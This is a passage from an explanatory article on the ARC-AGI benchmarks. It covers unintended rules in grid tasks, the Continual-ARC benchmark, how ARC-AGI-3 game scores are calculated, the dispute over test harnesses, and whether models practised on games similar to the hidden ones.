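In a follow-up, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and gave it ten new versions of the tests. It failed at least one version in 15 of the 20 tasks, but its programs still worked on as many as 10,000 further examples. On these tasks, the model seems to have found a rule that works throughout the generator's range but applied it unreliably.

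The models did far worse on 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote by hand. Their programs were right for 6% to 25% of these tasks, and they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%. The models had probably practised on the public training tasks, so some of their apparent grasp of those rules may have come from familiarity. But the researchers also judged the new tasks to be harder than the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much came from familiarity.

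Mondorf and colleagues looked for evidence inside a model by recording the numbers that Qwen3.5-27B computes just after it reads a task's demonstrations. They compared each task's numbers with those from two other tasks, one that used the same operation (such as recolouring or moving objects) and one that didn't. In the middle of the network, the task with the same operation was the closer match 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Similarities in how the grids looked explained little of this result.

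The network therefore detects what happens to the objects, even in quite different scenes. It was much less sensitive to how the rule selects objects, at 58%. A solver can work out that something has to be recoloured and still choose the wrong objects, as o3 did when it selected them by the largest number. But these are only correlations, and the researchers have not established that the model uses this information when it answers.

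### Is the task to blame?

If a rule fits every demonstration and produces the accepted output, one can argue that the solver solved the task and that the task's author should have chosen better examples. The falling task supports this argument, since an extra demonstration with a block in the middle row would have shown which rule was intended.

The researchers concede much of this. Beger's team describes unintended rules as differing from what the task's author had in mind, not as errors, and *PotARCin* acknowledges that several rules can fit the same demonstrations. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* acknowledges that a few of its tasks are ambiguous or allow shortcuts. For generated tasks, Nishat and colleagues' criteria for validity require that the generator not allow unintended shortcuts.

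The input format may also partly explain the shortcuts. A person who sees a red square and a blue one has no reason to treat one colour as greater than the other, but a solver that receives them as 2 and 1 can compare the numbers. The people in the study saw colours, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts if they had to work from numbers.

But no task author can rule out every alternative. "Blocks fall, unless the grid has exactly 17 columns" also fits the falling task, and would still fit after almost any pair the author added. Every solver must therefore prefer some rules to others, and ARC-AGI assumes a preference for simple rules built from Core Knowledge. A reasonable test of a task is whether people who see the same demonstrations settle on the same rule. In ConceptARC, when people got the grid right and gave a clear rule, it was the intended one 91% of the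 time.

The task can't be blamed for every failure to find the intended rule. About 6% of o3's correct grids and 9% of Claude's came with a rule that didn't fit the demonstrations.

If a model faithfully applies a legitimate rule of its own, its answers in the other tests should agree with its own program, even where the benchmark marks them wrong. *PotARCin* checked this in cases where the program fitted all of a task's original pairs but the model failed another test. The model's answer agreed with its program in only 21% of these cases, so most of the failures were inconsistencies, which better demonstrations would not necessarily have prevented.

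### Learning across tasks

All these tests examine one task at a time. In 2019, Chollet suggested another format in which a solver could request more examples from a generator, submit answers repeatedly and be scored on how much help it used. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) built a benchmark on this idea and extended it over a long series of tasks.

In the main version, a system sees each of 25 public training tasks eight times, with a new input from RE-ARC each time and other tasks in between. It starts without demonstrations. It loses one point for each demonstration it requests and one for each wrong answer, up to eight of each. If it fails altogether, it loses 16 points, so a system that requests three demonstrations and gives one wrong answer before answering correctly loses four points, a quarter of the maximum.

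The system may keep notes, programs or changed weights between tasks. If it stored "move down two rows" for the falling task, it would succeed on three-row grids but lose a point on the first taller one. It could then buy another demonstration and correct the rule, which the ordinary format doesn't allow.

After 200 inputs, the researchers freeze the system and test it on new inputs for the same 25 tasks and on 100 tasks that were not in the series. The table shows how much each of four methods saved with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, compared with the same method when its memory was wiped before every input.

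| What the system kept | Saving on the 25 known tasks | Saving on the 100 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations it had bought | 37% | None |
| Notes written by the model in an agent harness | None | None |
| A program for each task, checked against the demonstrations | 65% | 3% (within chance) |
| Changed weights | 57% | 29% |

The notes failed partly because the harness often didn't show the model the relevant rule. GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, wrote down a rule for every task but got the relevant one back on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a task recurred. When the researchers told GLM to write, check and reuse programs, it saved 74% on the known tasks, but still nothing measurable on the others.

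Only the changed weights helped with other tasks. The researchers trained Qwen to imitate GLM, which had expert instructions, so Qwen did not learn independently. It also had to learn to use the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 other tasks in the harness and 31 in a simpler set-up without one. After training, it solved about 50, so learning to use the harness can't by itself explain roughly 20 of the additional tasks.

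Lenton and colleagues also trained Qwen on a wider range of tasks. With 50 tasks instead of 25, the saving on the other tasks rose from 29% to 40%, but with 100 tasks it was 39%.

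## Did the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 solve the problem?

The Foundation wanted ARC-AGI-3 to be a test that models could not beat by training on similar tasks. It switched from grid puzzles to games, published only a few, and made the hidden games unlike the public ones.

The best model scored 0.5% on the games when they launched in March 2026, and another model scored 99.9% in September. It is still unclear how much of the rise came from better reasoning about unfamiliar games and how much from practice on similar ones.

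### What the player has to work out

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. AI models are told only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) analyses the opening of ls20, one of the public games. The arrow keys move a small square through a maze, and a yellow bar at the edge of the screen gets shorter with every move. Stepping on a plus sign changes a symbol in the corner. The player has to discover all this by experimenting, then work out that the symbol must match a shape inside a box before the square can enter the box and finish the level.

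Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. The first level is a tutorial, which random play can sometimes complete. In the game ls20, random play completes it once in 355 attempts.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, random search could solve a few of the games in a 2025 preview without any reasoning. The winner of the preview contest used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on the hidden games, mostly by trying many such actions. *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's paper, therefore limits random wins on the later levels to one in 10,000 attempts, and describes automatic tests of up to a million random moves.

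### Hidden games of a different kind

ARC-AGI-2 had far more public tasks than hidden ones. ARC-AGI-3 reverses this, with 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, half of them semi-private and half private. The public games are easier and are meant only to demonstrate the format. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public ones.

This protects the hidden games better, but it makes overfitting harder to detect. The evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2 were equally hard, so a much lower score on the hidden tasks suggested overfitting. In ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games are harder than the public ones, so any system would be expected to score lower on them, even without overfitting.

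The Foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting:

- In task-specific overfitting, a developer prepares a system using the same games on which it will be tested. As a demonstration, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It never puts public scores on its official leaderboard.
- In domain-specific overfitting, a developer prepares a system for this type of game in general. The developer might train it on thousands of generated look-alikes, or write useful strategies into its harness.

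For example, a developer could generate 100,000 mazes with switches, move counters and locked boxes. Even if none of them matched a hidden game, a model trained on them would learn to test each key, find the counter and look for two matching shapes. These skills would help in many ARC-AGI-3 games but perhaps not in much else.

The Foundation wants its official leaderboard to show how well models do without special preparation. It runs the tests with its own software, so it can exclude special harnesses. But it can't see what a company used for training, so it can't exclude models trained on generated games.

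Such practice is also easy to produce. ARC Prize released its open-source game engine in January 2026, two months before the launch, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The engine runs games at more than 2,000 frames per second and detects wins automatically, so a developer doesn't need a separate program to check answers. The designers tested their games for novelty against each other and against existing video games, but they couldn't compare them with games in a company's private training data.

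### Scoring by the number of actions

A player's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes. Reasoning and running code are free, since only moves in the game count. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses the median as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

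If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the level score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. The table shows other results for the same baseline.

| AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 115% (156% before the cap) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

(The equation printed in the Foundation's paper applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. The paper's own explanation and the current rules both put the limit at 115%.)

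According to the paper, the Foundation saves money by stopping official runs once a model has taken five times as many actions as a human. A completed level in these runs therefore earns at least 4%, and a model that would have needed more actions than the limit gets nothing.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A model that completes only the first level, the tutorial, gets at most 1/21, or about 5%, and a model that completes everything except the last level gets at most 15/21, or about 71%. The overall score is the average across all games.

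The Foundation revised the scoring formula once, on 14 April 2026. Until then, the baseline was the second-best person's performance on each level, and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. An early choice in a game could make it impossible to match an exceptionally lucky person, and a player who beat the baseline on nearly every level could still lose points for one poor level. The revision raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so it explains almost none of the later rise.

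The higher cap changes what a perfect score means. Suppose a player reaches the cap on the first five levels of a six-level game, but needs 11 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 10. Under the old cap, its score would have been 95%. Now the extra credit from the first five levels makes up for the last one, and its score is 100%. ARC Prize writes that an AI with a score of 100% has matched or beaten the median person on every level, but under the current formula it could be slightly worse on some.

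A score of 100% is also far above what a typical person achieves. The baseline for each level includes only the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't lower it. In total, across the 25 public games, people completed all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. As with ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one.

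The formula comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the percentage of solved tasks does, because it penalises a player who needs a lot of experience with a game. But it only counts experience from the moment the game starts. A model that finishes a level in ten actions because it reasons well gets the same score as one that does so because it has played 100,000 similar mazes.

### From 0.5% to 100%

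The table shows some of ARC Prize's published scores for the semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the model's visible replies from earlier turns. The Provider Adapter harness also carries forward the model's hidden reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
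| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | Provider Adapter |

At launch, the other leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Completing only the tutorials at human speed would have earned several times as much. The next generation scored about the same. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

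ARC Prize doesn't state which harness it used for the scores in its overall list of results. The GPT-6 Astra score in that list is the one from the Provider Adapter, so the November scores for Claude and Gemini probably come from the same kind of harness. Faisal confirms that the GPT-6.2 Astra score does.

Many models still score low on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scored 10%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 6% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%, although all three solved more than half of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Scores are much more sharply divided on ARC-AGI-3 than on the grid puzzles.

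The contest scores rose quickly too. Entrants have to run an open model offline on one graphics card, with nine hours for all the games. At the end of June, a program called The Duck led with 1.21%. Its makers, Tufa Labs, won the final in December with 72.56%. The contest allows systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so this score doesn't show what an unprepared model can do.

### The dispute over the harness

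OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, because it had beaten commercial video games and solved an old problem in mathematics. They found two causes in ARC Prize's software.

After every action, the software discarded the model's hidden reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 screens.

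OpenAI ran the same model with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the hidden reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

In its paper, the Foundation had already justified a minimal interface by comparing the official test to a person walking into its testing centre without preparation. It argued that a future general intelligence wouldn't need outside help designed for the task. A common interface also puts all companies' models under the same conditions. ARC Prize repeated this fairness argument in its reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had connected to the model through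 an outdated interface that lacked some features.

The comparison with a person supports OpenAI on one point, because people remember what they were thinking before their last move. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves adds no information about the game, so it seems quite different from giving the model a strategy. The Foundation's argument is stronger against harnesses that contain advice about ARC-AGI-3 or tools made for it.

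In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the model's performance. In the Standard harness, the model did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without hidden reasoning, the model reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness preserved. The Standard harness seems to measure both how well a model takes notes and how well it learns a game.

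Astra scores far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with either kind of harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Reporters and readers often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. For that other kind of harness, the nearest available comparison is Astra's 99.9% on the hidden games with Sol's 38.3% on the easier public ones.

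ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of result. This seems the best solution because buyers will normally use the model with its memory features on, while researchers comparing companies may want them off.

### Does a special harness work on new games?

Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games. It then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35.

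The Foundation concluded that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. This example supports the conclusion only partly, because the harness worked on tr87 and failed on bp35, and the researchers had built it for three other games. bp35 is also very hard for people. Only 2 of 14 finished it, the lowest success rate in the public set, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

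Later harnesses did much better on the public games. The Next Web reports that one from NVIDIA took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. The harness may have improved the model's performance, but the difference between these scores doesn't measure by how much, because the 30.2% comes from the semi-private games, while Banwait lists NVIDIA's 100% as a self-reported score on the public ones.

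Banwait's own system combines an open model with software that describes each screen and lets the model act by writing Python programs. Its efficiency averaged about 60% in two runs on the public games, but it scored only 16.53% on the hidden contest games.

That drop doesn't prove overfitting either. The public average gives every level the same weight, while the contest score gives more weight to later levels. The hidden games are also harder. If the contest used all 55 private games, the system had about ten minutes of running time per game instead of 20.

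### Did the models practise on similar games?

Memorising the public games can't explain scores near 100% on hidden games that use different mechanics. Training on generated games could at least partly explain them, but the companies have disclosed very little about such training. OpenAI's article on GPT-5.6 Sol covers the test settings but not whether the model had trained on similar games. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't cover the training data.

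Claude Opus 5, the best-documented case, scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic didn't explain the gain and had developed the model after the format became public. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 had written the mechanics of some games as algebra, including equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

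The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

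Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same type. A model that can state the rules before its first move must already know something relevant, though that could be ordinary knowledge of video games. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, replied that one weak result might be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games even though it was far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

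Both explanations could be partly right. Training on many kinds of interactive puzzles could teach a model to explore and revise its ideas, but help most on the games most like those in training. The gap between scores on the two benchmarks doesn't measure the inflation precisely, because the scores use different scales and the games may differ in difficulty.

The Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the Foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. It now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which the leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand the mechanics.

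Astra also kept compact notes on each game. In a game where the player lengthens and shortens coloured bars, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", using numbers for the colours. These notes suggest that Astra tracked how the game worked rather than just trying moves at random. They can't show where it learned to do this, because a model trained on similar games would probably keep such notes too.

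The Foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there isn't enough evidence to call Astra a general intelligence. The model is efficient only in the number of actions it takes. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, whereas the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

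### Is the difficulty in seeing the screen?

Banwait argues that models struggled mainly because they misread the games. As in the grid puzzles, a language model has to reconstruct the layout from a list of numbers, and in the games, a mistake about a wall can waste hundreds of moves.

In October 2026, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. The human baseline was about ten actions.

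| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, with the option of writing Python programs | 6 |

These differences are large, but Banwait ran this comparison only once, on a tutorial level, so a lucky first move could have changed the order of the last three rows.

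Results from Banwait's full system give much weaker support. With each screen, its software gives the model a briefing that lists facts such as "reachable in 6 steps" and guesses about what each object does. Average efficiency on the public games was 59.4% without the briefing and 63.5% with it, again with one run each. If perception were the main obstacle for this system, the gain would probably be larger, although the model may already have learned enough from the pictures and other information it received without the briefing.

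The Foundation disagrees, concluding from the 97.1% on tr87 that models could read the grids well enough through the ordinary text interface. OpenAI also says the games send its model each screen as text, and Sol improved greatly without any change to that format. The strongest models can apparently manage without pictures, but weaker ones may still lose many moves by misreading the screen.

The guesses that Banwait's software made about objects also show how knowledge of one game can mislead in another. For instance, it guessed that a long bar at the edge was a move counter and that identical small shapes were lives. When Banwait tested the software on 23 public games that he hadn't used to develop it, its geometric facts were always right, but its guesses were right only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the type of guess. This is why the briefing gives the model a one-move test for each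 guess.

He also trained a model on its own successful games. It became better at predicting the moves in its training examples but worse at playing new games. One attempt by an independent researcher with limited hardware doesn't show what a large company could achieve, but practice on games evidently doesn't always produce a general skill.

### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation had always expected to need new versions as models improved. It planned to make 2026 the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest and then focus mainly on ARC-AGI-3, but by September a model had almost reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 too.

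In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize acknowledged that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. It was then exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, which is a system's ability to improve itself and use those improvements to make more. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation and sketch how their program AlexNot might approach it.

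Such a test would be harder to practise for in the way the Foundation fears. Developers can check automatically whether a model has won a generated game, but no program can easily judge whether a new idea is original and useful. Testers would have the same difficulty scoring the answers.
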